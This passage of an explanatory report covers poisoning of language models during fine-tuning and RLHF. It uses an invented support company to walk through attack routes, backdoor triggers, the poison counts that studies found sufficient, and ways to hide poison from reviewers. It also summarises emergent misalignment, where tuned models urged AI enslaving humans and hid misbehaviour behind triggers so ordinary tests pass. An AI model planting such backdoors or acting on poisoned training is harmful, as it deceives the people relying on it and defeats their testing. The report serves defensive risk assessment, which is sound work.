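# Model poisoning during retraining and fine-tuning: attack routes, detection and likelihood

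## What poisoning is, and how models are retrained and fine-tuned

Model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an AI model through its training data or the file that stores it. A successful attack makes the model do something its owner never intended, either for everyone who uses it or only under conditions the attacker chose. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known poisoning attack, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006, and the first backdoor attack, on image classifiers, to 2017.

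Since then, the number of places where models are trained has grown. A few developers build large general models, and many other organisations train these models further, some repeatedly. Each round of training brings in new data and new people.

### How a model gets its behaviour

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. Each training step shows the model some text, measures how far its prediction of the next word-piece was from the real one, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. People don't write the resulting rules and can't simply read them from the weights.

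Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses a very large body of general text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, on a smaller, chosen set of examples or with feedback.

A company that sells accounting software might want a model to answer its support tickets. It goes to a hosting site and downloads an open model, one whose developer has published the weights. The file is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights.

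The company begins with supervised fine-tuning, training the model to reproduce good replies to 40,000 old tickets. Many of the original replies were poor, so it pays labellers to rewrite them. It also buys example dialogues from a data vendor for subjects with few tickets, and scrapes some public forum posts about its software.

The company then trains the support model on feedback from customers, who rate the replies they get, and from labellers, who compare pairs of drafts. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the company uses those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which reply a person would prefer. It then adjusts the support model to write replies that the reward model scores higher.

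Changing every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so the company may instead train an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the base model's behaviour. The best-known kind, LoRA, keeps a block of weights W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 adapter for that block holds about 131,000, less than one percent as many. People can share the adapter file, load it on top of the base model, or merge it in permanently.

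Products and customers' questions change, so every month the company retrains the model with the new tickets and ratings. It can start again from the original open model and train on the whole enlarged archive, or continue from last month's checkpoint and train on the new tickets only. If a bad ticket gets in, deleting it from the archive removes its influence at the next retraining only if the company starts again from the original model. A checkpoint trained on the ticket already has that influence in its weights.

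The company is invented, but the arrangement is common. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, fine-tunes open-weight models for support work on anonymised customer data. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that practically all the company's English chat and email conversations now run on its own model. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, built its Composer 2.5 model on an open checkpoint from the Chinese lab Moonshot. A monthly cycle is slow by current standards. Cursor has described using its users' interactions as a training signal and producing a new checkpoint every five hours.

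### Two ways in, and a name with more than one meaning

Data poisoning means planting or altering training data so that the company's own training run corrupts the weights, without the attacker ever touching the model. Weight tampering means changing or replacing the weights directly, for instance by publishing a doctored copy of an open model or swapping the checkpoint on the company's server.

Some sources use "model poisoning" for both data poisoning and direct tampering with the model, and some only for the second. *Development-time threats*, a guide from the software-security organisation OWASP, uses the broad sense, which covers poisoned data, tampering inside the development environment and poisoned models from a supplier. NIST and the Irish cyber security centre's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (NCSC-IE, 2026) reserve the term for attacks in which the attacker controls the model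 and its parameters. Google's *Risks* avoids the term and lists "Data Poisoning" and "Model Source Tampering" as separate entries. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the term when the attacker alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model, even if the attacker altered the data too.

The distinction matters because an assessor who rates "model poisoning" as unlikely may have considered only a break-in to the weight store, and not the tickets. This report uses the term in the broad sense, covering both data and weight tampering, because the support company's model misbehaves either way. Tampering with training code counts as weight tampering, since it corrupts the weights without changing the data.

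### The attacker's aim as a formula

Call f the model the company would have got from clean training, and g the model it actually has. Let x be an ordinary input, T(x) the same input with the attacker's condition added, and y* the output the attacker wants. Then the aim is:

- g(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary inputs
- g(T(x)) = y* for triggered inputs

The planted behaviour is called a backdoor, and the condition that activates it is called the trigger. The first line keeps the attack hidden, because the company tests g on ordinary tickets and it passes. The second line describes the behaviour the attacker wants.

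A trigger can be a rare word, a topic, a writing style or a language. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating triggers as conditional patterns rather than single strings. In the limiting case, which Fendley and colleagues call an identity trigger, the attacker adds nothing to the input when the model is in use (T(x) = x), and the behaviour appears whenever a customer happens to raise the chosen subject.

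The wanted output need not be one fixed sentence either. Fendley and colleagues let the attacker define a success function S, which returns 1 if the output has the wanted property (an insult, say), 0 if it does not, and something in between for partial success. Two measurements follow:

- attack success rate = the sum of S(g(T(x))) over the triggered test inputs, divided by the number of those inputs
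- clean performance = the average score of g on ordinary test inputs, set against the score of f

Suppose a researcher puts the trigger into 200 test tickets and gets the attacker's reply on 180 of them, an attack success rate of 90%. On 1,000 ordinary tickets, g answers 910 correctly and f answers 915, a gap that chance alone could produce. The company sees only this accuracy comparison, and only if it has a clean f. Measuring the attack success rate requires knowing the trigger, so attackers and researchers who planted the backdoor themselves can do it, but defenders seldom can. The rate also needs a baseline, since a clean model may sometimes give the "attacker's" reply too.

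The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training set, and the poison rate is their share of it. If an attacker plants 200 of the 40,000 tickets in an archive, the count is 200 and the rate is 0.5%. If the archive then doubles in size with no new poisoned tickets, the count stays the same but the rate halves, so it matters whether the attack's success depends on the count or the rate.

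### Damage, bias and backdoors

Some attackers don't use a trigger. The crudest aim is untargeted damage, which makes the model worse at everything. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives label flipping as the typical method: the attacker attaches wrong answers to training examples, and overall performance drops. NIST describes an early case in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to discard legitimate mail. This damage usually shows up in standard performance measures, so it is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

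Targeted bias without a trigger is harder to see. Suppose the support model answers well on everything, except that it steers anyone who asks about payroll towards one firm's paid add-on. Payroll is a small share of tickets, so the overall score hardly moves. A tester would have to check which product the payroll answers recommend. Fendley and colleagues review an attack in which politically slanted examples gave a model a slant that extended to subjects the examples didn't cover. The bias can also affect safety. A model may come to refuse fewer harmful requests across the board, which Li and colleagues call safety alignment drift. They found in their own experiments that entirely benign fine-tuning examples can also have this effect, so drift alone doesn't prove that there was an attacker.

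Backdoors are the hardest to find because, according to OWASP, there is no code to review, people can't interpret the parameters by looking at them, and testers mostly try normal cases. But backdoors require more from the attacker, who, as NIST points out, must control data both in training, to plant the association, and in use, to present the trigger. Presenting the trigger to a support desk is easy, since anyone can open a ticket.

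OWASP treats "targeted" poisoning and backdoors as the same thing, while NIST uses "targeted" only for attacks that affect a few chosen inputs and need no trigger pattern.

### What counts and what does not

Most borderline cases can be settled by asking whether the model's weights changed and, if so, whether someone deliberately caused the change without the knowledge of the people who rely on the model.

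In a prompt injection attack, a model follows instructions hidden in its input, such as a customer's support ticket. The effect can be serious, but prompt injection is not poisoning because it does not change the model's weights. NIST therefore classifies it as an attack on a model in use.

Whether corrupted retrieval documents count as poisoning is more disputed. Many support systems look up help articles and paste them into the model's input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, so an attacker who alters the articles can change the answers. Like most of the literature, *ToxicRAG* (2026), which presents an attack of this kind, distinguishes data poisoning, which affects learned parameters, from poisoning the document store, which needs no retraining. OWASP counts both as poisoning because the documents steer the model just as training data does and deserve the same protection.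 They do deserve the same protection, but the definition here excludes retrieval poisoning because the remedies differ. Deleting a bad article keeps it out of the next answer, whereas corrupted weights stay corrupted until someone retrains or replaces them.

If a company retrains on its own tickets, though, a ticket with injected instructions can later become a training example. If the ticket's author planned for that, the same text is also data poisoning. NCSC-IE cites Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an early example. In 2016, Tay was meant to learn from its conversations on Twitter, but users flooded it with abuse, and within 24 hours it was producing abuse of its own.

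Data can drift naturally, without an attacker. The property company Zillow closed its home-buying programme in 2021, after losing around $300 million, because a pricing model built on past sales could not keep up with a fast-changing market. The usual remedy for drift is retraining, which gives an attacker a chance to poison the model. NIST describes attack detectors for industrial plants that operators retrain on live readings to follow gradual changes in the equipment. An attacker who imitates a faulty sensor during retraining can cause the detector to miss a later attack.

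Honest labelling errors can look identical to label flipping in a dataset. OWASP puts accidental false data outside the scope of security, which is correct as a definition but of little practical help, because a data file does not show intent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the related point that poisoned data is hard to tell from noisy data. A company that finds 300 wrong replies about payroll cannot tell from the replies alone whether they came from a saboteur or a confused labeller. A filter strict enough to catch sabotage will also remove a good deal of clean data. The share of clean items that it wrongly flags is its false positive rate.

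In the last case, a customer removes the safeguards from a model they are tuning for their own use. The customer changes the weights deliberately, and Li and colleagues' definition of a fine-tuning attack is broad enough to include this. If the customer uses a provider's tuning service, the provider may well object. But nobody who relies on the model is deceived about what it is. NIST calls this "fine-tuning circumvention" and treats it as misuse, which seems the better classification. If the customer then uploads the same weights to a sharing site and presents them as an ordinary support model, it becomes poisoning.

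### Who can write to what

Each kind of attacker can reach some of the company's material and not the rest.

| Who | What they can write to | What poisoning could look like |
|---|---|---|
| Public contributor | Forum posts and web pages that the company scrapes | Posts that pass for ordinary questions and answers |
| Data vendor | The example dialogues the company buys | Altered examples inside a normal delivery |
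| Labeller | Rewritten replies; comparisons between drafts | Wrong replies or skewed preferences on one subject |
| User | Their own tickets and ratings | Many accounts sending similar tickets or ratings |
| Employee | The ticket archive, training code and stored checkpoints | Edited records, changed code or a swapped file |
| Model host, or anyone who uploads to it | The base model and adapters that the company downloads | A doctored file under a plausible name |

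The first four can reach only data, so they depend on the company to train the model on it. Li and colleagues find that data-only access is the most common assumption in the research. The model host can supply corrupted weights without seeing a ticket. An employee may be able to corrupt either the data or the weights. Google mentions insiders who submit poisoned prompt-and-response pairs for tuning, and NCSC-IE imagines a disgruntled worker at an electricity grid who falsifies past usage figures until the forecasts cause shortages.

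The rows overlap in practice. A single forum post can reach the support model through the company's own scraper, through the vendor's dialogues, or through the open model's pretraining, years before the company downloaded that model. To find out which route the post took, the company needs provenance, a record of where its data and weights came from and who has changed them since.

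## Poisoned examples in supervised fine-tuning

Several kinds of outsiders can get text into the archive that the support company uses for supervised fine-tuning. The risk to the company depends on how many examples an attacker needs and whether that number grows with the archive.

### How a few examples create a condition

The loss on a training example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the reply in the data, and training raises that probability. Suppose an attacker plants tickets that contain a trigger and the attacker's reply, and the model initially assigns this reply a probability of one in a thousand. The loss on such a ticket is −ln(0.001), or about 6.9, compared with about 0.7 for an ordinary ticket whose reply has a probability of one half. Larger errors tend to produce larger weight changes, so at first a poisoned ticket changes the weights more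 than a typical clean one does.

Training can lower the loss on the poisoned tickets in two ways. It can make the model more likely to give the attacker's reply to every ticket, or only to tickets that contain the trigger. The first change makes the model worse on thousands of clean tickets, and training on those tickets soon reverses it. The second does not affect performance on the clean tickets.

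A toy model with two weights makes this exact. Let t be 1 if a ticket contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the probability of the attacker's reply, and let y be 1 if the reply in the data is the attacker's and 0 otherwise. Then:

- p = 1 / (1 + e^−(u + v·t))
- slope of the loss with respect to u = p − y
- slope of the loss with respect to v = (p − y) · t

The weight u is the model's general tendency to give the attacker's reply, and v is how much the trigger adds to it. On a clean ticket t is 0, so the slope for v is zero. Even a hundred thousand clean tickets therefore leave v unchanged, though they keep u low. Every poisoned ticket raises v. If u stays at −7 and v reaches 10, the model gives the attacker's reply to fewer than one in a thousand ordinary tickets and to 95% of triggered ones.

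A real language model uses the same weights for the trigger and everything else, so clean training disturbs the association a little. The poisoned examples also have to pair the trigger with the same kind of reply, or their updates would largely cancel. With those reservations, the toy model makes the testable prediction that success should depend on the poison count and hardly at all on the poison rate.

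### The count matters more than the rate

In 2023 Alexander Wan and three colleagues poisoned the instruction data of T5, an older language model, and found that as few as 100 examples could make it treat chosen words and phrases as negative. Neither they nor those who followed them studied how the attack's success depends on the mix of clean and poisoned data, so it was unclear whether 100 examples would still be enough in a dataset a hundred times the size. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

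They began with pretraining. Larger models train on more text, and earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of it. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens (word-pieces) per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the text at random. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and twice as much clean text. They trained three models for each set-up, 72 in all. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured this by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as a successful attack.

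The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this gave it no visible protection. In the training curves in Anthropic's account of the project, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by 400 or more in the larger ones. If anything, the smallest was the hardest to poison, so "near-constant" describes the number of documents needed more accurately than "constant".

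To check that the pattern didn't depend on gibberish, the team took a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poison rate from 0.1% to 5%, and runs with the same number of poisoned examples had about the same success rate. However, when they packed many poisoned examples into a single batch (the group of examples behind one weight update), the attack needed more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates that contain poison. An attacker whose examples are scattered thinly through a large dataset gets those separate updates automatically.

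The fine-tuning experiments are closer to the support company's situation. In the first, the team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that refuses harmful requests, and tried to make it comply whenever a trigger followed the request. The training set combined three kinds of example:

- ordinary instruction data
- harmful questions with the trigger, followed by harmful answers
- an equal number of harmful questions without the trigger, followed by refusals

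The refusals teach the model when the condition does not apply. The team varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, trained for a single pass and took the median of five runs for each combination. The result depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly changed it. The curve they fitted to these runs levels off at a success rate of 86%. They also examined more closely one model trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96% of the harmful requests that contained the trigger. It behaved normally on all the requests without a trigger and on 93% of those with a near-miss of the trigger.

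Souly and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service, which lets customers upload data but gives them no access to the weights. Making this model comply with harmful requests took more poisoned examples than it did with Llama. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains models. They also planted the backdoor that makes the model switch to German, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. At all three sizes, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. The evidence is weakest at the largest size, where cost limited them to one run for most poison counts.

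The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, had a much larger effect than the amount of clean data. In the 1,000-example dataset, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A lower learning rate therefore makes the attack somewhat harder, but the attacker still needs few poisoned examples.

Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the German-switching runs. With n examples in total and β of them poisoned:

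- attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 37 in a dataset of 100,000. The team measured 50 to 90, so the formula is a poor guide to the actual number needed, and the team warns that small changes in the data produce different equations. The formula is more informative about how that number grows. It increases with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which barely grows across realistic dataset sizes.

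The order of the training examples also matters. The attack on Llama worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through the data, as they are when a company shuffles it. Concentrating them at the end worked about as well if there were 100 or more, but failed when the learning rate shrank towards zero over the run, as it does in many training recipes. When they were concentrated at the start, the clean training that followed mostly removed their effect. However, in a run of 10,000 examples, 20 poisoned ones left a backdoor when they came first but not when they came last. The team guesses that the earlier clean training had made the behaviour harder to learn, but says it has no good explanation.

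Anthropic describes the planted behaviours as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce vulnerable code or bypass safeguards than ones that produce gibberish. This caution fits the pretraining experiments better than the fine-tuning ones, since compliance with harmful requests is not a low-stakes behaviour. Compliance may be easy to plant, though, because a model that refuses a question often has the answer, and the backdoor only has to remove the refusal. Souly and colleagues also leave open whether such backdoors survive realistic later training, and they note that the practical difficulty of getting poison into fine-tuning data is less well studied than for web text.

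Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a higher-stakes behaviour: running an attacker's command in response to a trigger. They poisoned the pretraining text of models, then used clean data to train those models into agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test task and counted the attack as successful if it worked at least once. With 0.1% of the text poisoned and a rare string as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 20% of tasks against a 4-billion-parameter agent. With 0.0005% poisoned, it succeeded on only 1.4%, even though that was still 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had sufficed for gibberish.

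This doesn't overturn the earlier finding, because Hu and colleagues kept the corpus at one size, so a lower rate always meant a lower count. But it shows that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour, and here also on what survives the clean training in between. More worryingly, success at the 0.1% rate reached 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary file path that users' own requests would contain. Success also rose with model size in every configuration, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% for the path trigger.

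A small number of poisoned examples may also be enough to corrupt a safety classifier, a model that screens requests for dangerous content, during fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, a study at Anthropic, Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that an insider could plausibly do this, and that the number of examples needed did not grow with the dataset. They suggest that AI companies restrict internal access to the data used to train these classifiers.

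### Ninety poisoned tickets

In a hypothetical case at the upper end of the measured range, an attacker has placed 90 poisoned tickets in the archive. A reviewer at the company reads tickets at random.

| Archive size | Poison rate | Success rate for GPT-3.5-turbo | Chance that 100 random tickets include a poisoned one | Tickets to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | above 80% | over 99.9% | 32 |
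| 10,000 | 0.9% | above 80% | 60% | 326 |
| 100,000 | 0.09% | above 80% | 9% | 3,273 |

The reviewer's work grows a hundredfold across the rows, while the attacker's stays the same. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one of 90 poisoned tickets, the reviewer has to read about 3.3% of the archive (1 − 0.05^(1/90)), whatever its size. Reading 100 tickets before each training run therefore gives a small company good protection but a large one almost none.

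The reviewer also has to recognise a poisoned ticket when reading it. If the attacker wrote carefully and only nine of the 90 look wrong to a human reader, the share to read rises to 28%, or about 28,000 tickets in the largest archive. Checking that many by hand is no longer sensible, and the company has to use automatic filters.

A larger archive also makes the attacker harder to notice. If a labeller handles 1% of all tickets, they handle 1,000 in an archive of 100,000 and would have to corrupt 9% of them, which a supervisor might notice. In an archive of a million, they handle 10,000 and need to corrupt less than 1%.

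The same arithmetic applies to monthly retraining. Poisoned tickets from January are still in the archive in December, and the many clean tickets added since then do little to weaken their effect. If the company starts again from the original open model each time, it should expect the training to plant the same backdoor again.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which clean data helps the attacker, and the poisoned examples have almost no effect without it.

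In one experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 600 poisoned examples alone. Each example began with a particular user's first name, asked for a bird species, and gave as its answer an American bird name that has been out of use since the nineteenth century. The trained model answered unrelated questions in a nineteenth-century manner 8.1% of the time when that user's name appeared. They then added 20,000 clean examples, which made the same requests under other names and gave bird names still in use as answers. The rate rose to 71.9% for the trigger name and stayed low for other names. In a training set of fixed size, the effect was strongest when poisoned and clean examples were mixed, and it almost vanished when all the examples were of one kind.

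Their explanation starts from an ambiguity. In the poisoned examples the trigger and the task always occur together, so the data give no reason to attribute the odd behaviour to one of them and not the other. A request for a bird name is a much larger part of the input than one first name, and training tends to attach the behaviour to the larger feature. The model then behaves oddly about birds and normally elsewhere. Clean bird requests rule that out, and the trigger is left as the only feature that predicts the old names. Clarke and colleagues put this into a small regression model. If L is the share of the behaviour that shows up on triggered questions, then:

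- L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of exactly the same kind. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to attach the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively, and c is much larger. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 matching clean examples raises L to 0.76. Under this formula, the attack also needs enough poisoned examples, because with only 100, L stays below 0.07 however much clean data the company adds.

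In another experiment, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers written by a copy of Qwen3-8B that had been told to answer only in German. On their own, 5,000 of these lists had no effect, but after the team mixed in 100,000 clean lists, the tuned model answered 72% of the triggered questions in German. With that much clean data, the effect required about 500 poisoned examples, well above the 50 to 90 that were enough in the German-switching runs on GPT-3.5-turbo. This is probably because the poisoned replies in those runs were in German, while the lists of numbers contained no German. The kind of clean data also matters. In the bird experiment, general instruction data had no effect, and modern names for the same species had the largest effect.

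Clarke and colleagues tested two small open language models and an image classifier with poison they had built themselves, so how common the effect is in practice remains unknown. In earlier studies, clean data sometimes made no difference and sometimes weakened the poison, for instance in preference feedback. But a ticket archive is an unusually good source of matching clean data, since thousands of tickets share one task and one format. The result also means that an obvious safety test can miss the danger. A company that distrusts a vendor's delivery might train a trial model on that delivery alone, see nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor when it mixes the delivery with its own tickets.

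### Triggers that pass for ordinary text

Most of the attacks above use a strange phrase as the trigger, which a filter can look for. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *PoisonForge*, instead used the type of task as the trigger. They fine-tuned 12 open models, from 2 billion to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples of 20 everyday tasks plus 10 poisoned examples of a further task, such as writing a poem from a title. The poisoned poems were competent, but each mentioned a year, an animal, a place or a person's name that the attacker had chosen. The attack succeeded if the tuned model included that item in new poems.

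With those 10 examples, 11 of the 12 models each passed a 70% success rate in the configuration where it was most vulnerable, and Qwen3-8B reached 91.5%. But the average success rate over all models and all 16 configurations was 38.8%. Mentioning the item five times in each poisoned example worked about twice as well as mentioning it once. Success fell from 34% for 100-word outputs to 12% for 1,000-word outputs. The item appeared in unrelated tasks less than 0.5% of the time on average, and scores on standard benchmarks changed by about one percentage point. Model size made no consistent difference.

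Ten poisoned examples is a surprisingly small number, and two features of the design help explain it. The models trained on each poisoned example six times. More importantly, the clean data contained no poems, so nothing in the fine-tuning set contradicted the poisoned ones.

In a real archive, some clean examples usually would push v down. Suppose t is 1 in the toy model whenever a ticket is about payroll. Clean payroll tickets then have t = 1 and y = 0, so they push v down, and training settles where p equals the poisoned share of all payroll tickets. With 90 poisoned tickets, p would be 90% if there were 100 payroll tickets in total, but only 9% if there were 1,000. If this carries over to real models, the near-constant count does not hold for topic triggers, and the attack's success depends on the poison rate within the topic. *PoisonForge* doesn't test this, because its target tasks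 and clean tasks never overlap. An attacker would then do best with a subject that few customers raise, such as a new product in its first weeks, and the company would gain real protection from having plenty of trusted examples on every subject it cares about.

Other results suggest that topic-level poison can work but is unreliable. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a study of how to audit for such poison, used 108 models poisoned with 10, 30 or 50 examples, and the attack reached a 60% success rate in 53 of them. The poison does not have to concern the target task. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) attacked a target task indirectly, through the worked reasoning that models learn from. Success on that task rose from 0% with clean data to over 80% with a 2% poison rate.

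A trigger can also be a style of writing. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used emotional tone. They classified tone as negative or positive and as calm or agitated, and chose one of the four combinations as the trigger. They used a language model to rewrite a small number of training instructions in that tone, checked with a similarity score that the meaning had stayed the same, and replaced the original responses with the attacker's fixed response. No word or sentence pattern appeared in all the rewritten instructions.

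They poisoned 364 examples, or 1%, of a general instruction dataset of about 36,400. The attack success rate was above 98.25% on their four main models, all of roughly 7 billion parameters, with little loss of performance on ordinary inputs. To check that the tone itself was responsible, they rewrote emotional inputs neutrally. The model's internal representations of these neutral versions moved back towards those of ordinary text, and none of the individual word cues they examined could fully account for the triggered behaviour. Filters that look for odd words did not stop the attack.

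This is a concern for a support desk because angry customers would trigger the backdoor every day without any help from an attacker. But a backdoor that fires on every angry ticket would be noticed within hours, especially if the planted reply is always the same. Unlike a curated instruction dataset, a support archive is also full of angry tickets with normal replies, which by the reasoning above should counteract the poisoned examples. Strong emotion was probably rare in the data behind Liu and colleagues' 98%, so the figure for a real complaints archive could be a good deal lower.

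An attack's success on one model is also weak evidence that it will work on another. When Li and colleagues ran published attacks under common conditions, success varied greatly between models and did not rise steadily with model size. One attack plants a backdoor in one language so that it also works in others. Its inventors reported near-perfect transfer on larger models, but the attack failed completely on the models of 1 to 4 billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested.

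### Narrow examples, broad changes

In all these attacks the model learns roughly what the examples show, but fine-tuning can also change its behavior in areas the examples don't cover. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe this effect, which they first reported in 2025 and named emergent misalignment, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security hole. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. In conversations unrelated to code, it also told users that AI should enslave humans, recommended crimes and praised Nazi ideology. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none of the original model's. For the newer GPT-4.1 the figure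 was about 50%.

In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, because an assistant that slips a flaw into someone's program unasked is acting against that person. Unlike models with their safeguards removed, the models that did change usually still refused openly harmful requests.

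Other teams have produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial tips and reckless advice on extreme sports, with misaligned answers in up to 40% of cases. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the 20% figure rests on eight questions that the original team picked afterwards for their interesting answers, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. They built a test of 240 unfinished sentences and compared models tuned on insecure code with models tuned on secure code. GPT-4o again showed the effect. Of 12 open models, only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one of the two.

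*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) nevertheless calls the effect robust across model families, sizes and tuning methods. The findings differ partly because the studies use different criteria. Schreiber and Goldstein require a statistically clear difference, in every run, from a matching model trained on secure code. Much of the other work tests whether shocking answers appear at all, often after training on medical or financial advice, which seems to produce the effect more readily than code does.

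The two main studies also disagree about whether stopping training early is a remedy. Betley and colleagues followed one 32-billion-parameter model through training and concluded that stopping early would not separate the coding skill from the misalignment. But in five of the seven runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the coding skill. They tested more models and much larger ones, so their result is the better guide for now. However, a company can use this remedy only if it tests its checkpoints for broad misbehaviour, and a company that measures only ticket accuracy has no reason to stop early.

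Researchers disagree about why narrow data generalises so broadly. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises one explanation, that "be harmful in general" is an easier solution for training to find than "be harmful in code only". The general solution gives a lower loss and is more stable, perhaps because the pretraining text already contains many examples of generally malicious characters. The title of *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) states a related view, that fine-tuning activates a character the model already had. Neither account easily explains why different bad data produce different results. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* reports that insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice produces models that recommend harmful things.

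An attacker could use the effect to corrupt a model's general conduct with data that contains no reference to it. A reviewer who searched the 6,000 coding examples for hateful or violent text would find none. However, all 6,000 answers were insecure, a poison rate of 100%, and nothing in the original experiment suggests that 90 such examples in a large clean archive would do the same.

With a trigger, Betley and colleagues could confine the misalignment to prompts that contained a chosen word, so that a model would pass ordinary tests. Clarke and colleagues combined a trigger with dilution. Their training sets held 970 examples, and in the poisoned ones the assistant cheated on small tasks under a particular system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). When every example was poisoned, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned,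 hardly more than the 4.3% before fine-tuning. When only a fifth were poisoned, about 194 examples, and the rest were honest answers under a normal prompt, 15.7% were misaligned. Under the normal prompt the rate was only 4.5%, so a tester who used only that prompt would have seen almost nothing unusual.

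## Poison through feedback, agent records and model-written data

Besides finished tickets and replies, the support company trains on ratings, logs of what its software did, and text that other models wrote. An attacker can corrupt any of these other sources without supplying question-and-answer pairs, but often has less control over what the model learns.

### How a dishonest rater corrupts the reward model

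In RLHF, the reward model learns from labellers' comparisons of drafts. It gives each reply a score r, and its training minimises this loss over all the comparisons:

- loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first reply. Suppose the reward model scores a polite refusal two points above a harmful answer. The loss is 0.13 if the rater honestly marks the refusal as better, and 2.13 if the rater swaps the two. If the rater swaps them only when the prompt contains a trigger, the reward model can fit both kinds of comparison by learning the trigger, as with poisoned tickets.

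In the next stage, the reward model scores the support model's own replies, and training penalises the support model for differing too much from its starting version. The rater has no direct influence at this stage because they can't write the replies or choose which ones the model tries.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) altered a public set of about 42,500 comparisons in which the same person had written each prompt and judged the replies. In some comparisons, they added a trigger word to the prompt and swapped the preferred and rejected replies. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the clean data favoured the safer reply in 73% of test pairs with the trigger. That figure fell to 42.5% when 0.5% of the comparisons (212) were poisoned, and to 28% when 5% were. On prompts without the trigger, accuracy stayed at about 74% even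 when 10% of the data was poisoned.

The chat model was much harder to corrupt. It gave harmful replies to triggered prompts only when the poison rate reached about 5%, or roughly 2,100 comparisons. A rate of 3% was enough if the attacker kept to one harmful topic or if the second stage ran twice. Once established, the backdoor also worked on kinds of harmful request that the poisoned data had not covered. Supervised fine-tuning on the same poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that worked as broadly.

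Rando and Tramèr think that falsifying 5% of the comparisons may be impractical. If the support company had 20 labellers with equal workloads, a single labeller would have to falsify all of their comparisons to reach 5%. The experiment also made the attack easier, because nobody checked the labels and the second stage reused the attacker's prompts. It used only one dataset size, so it doesn't show whether a company with ten times as many comparisons would be ten times as hard to attack.

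### Rewards need something to work on

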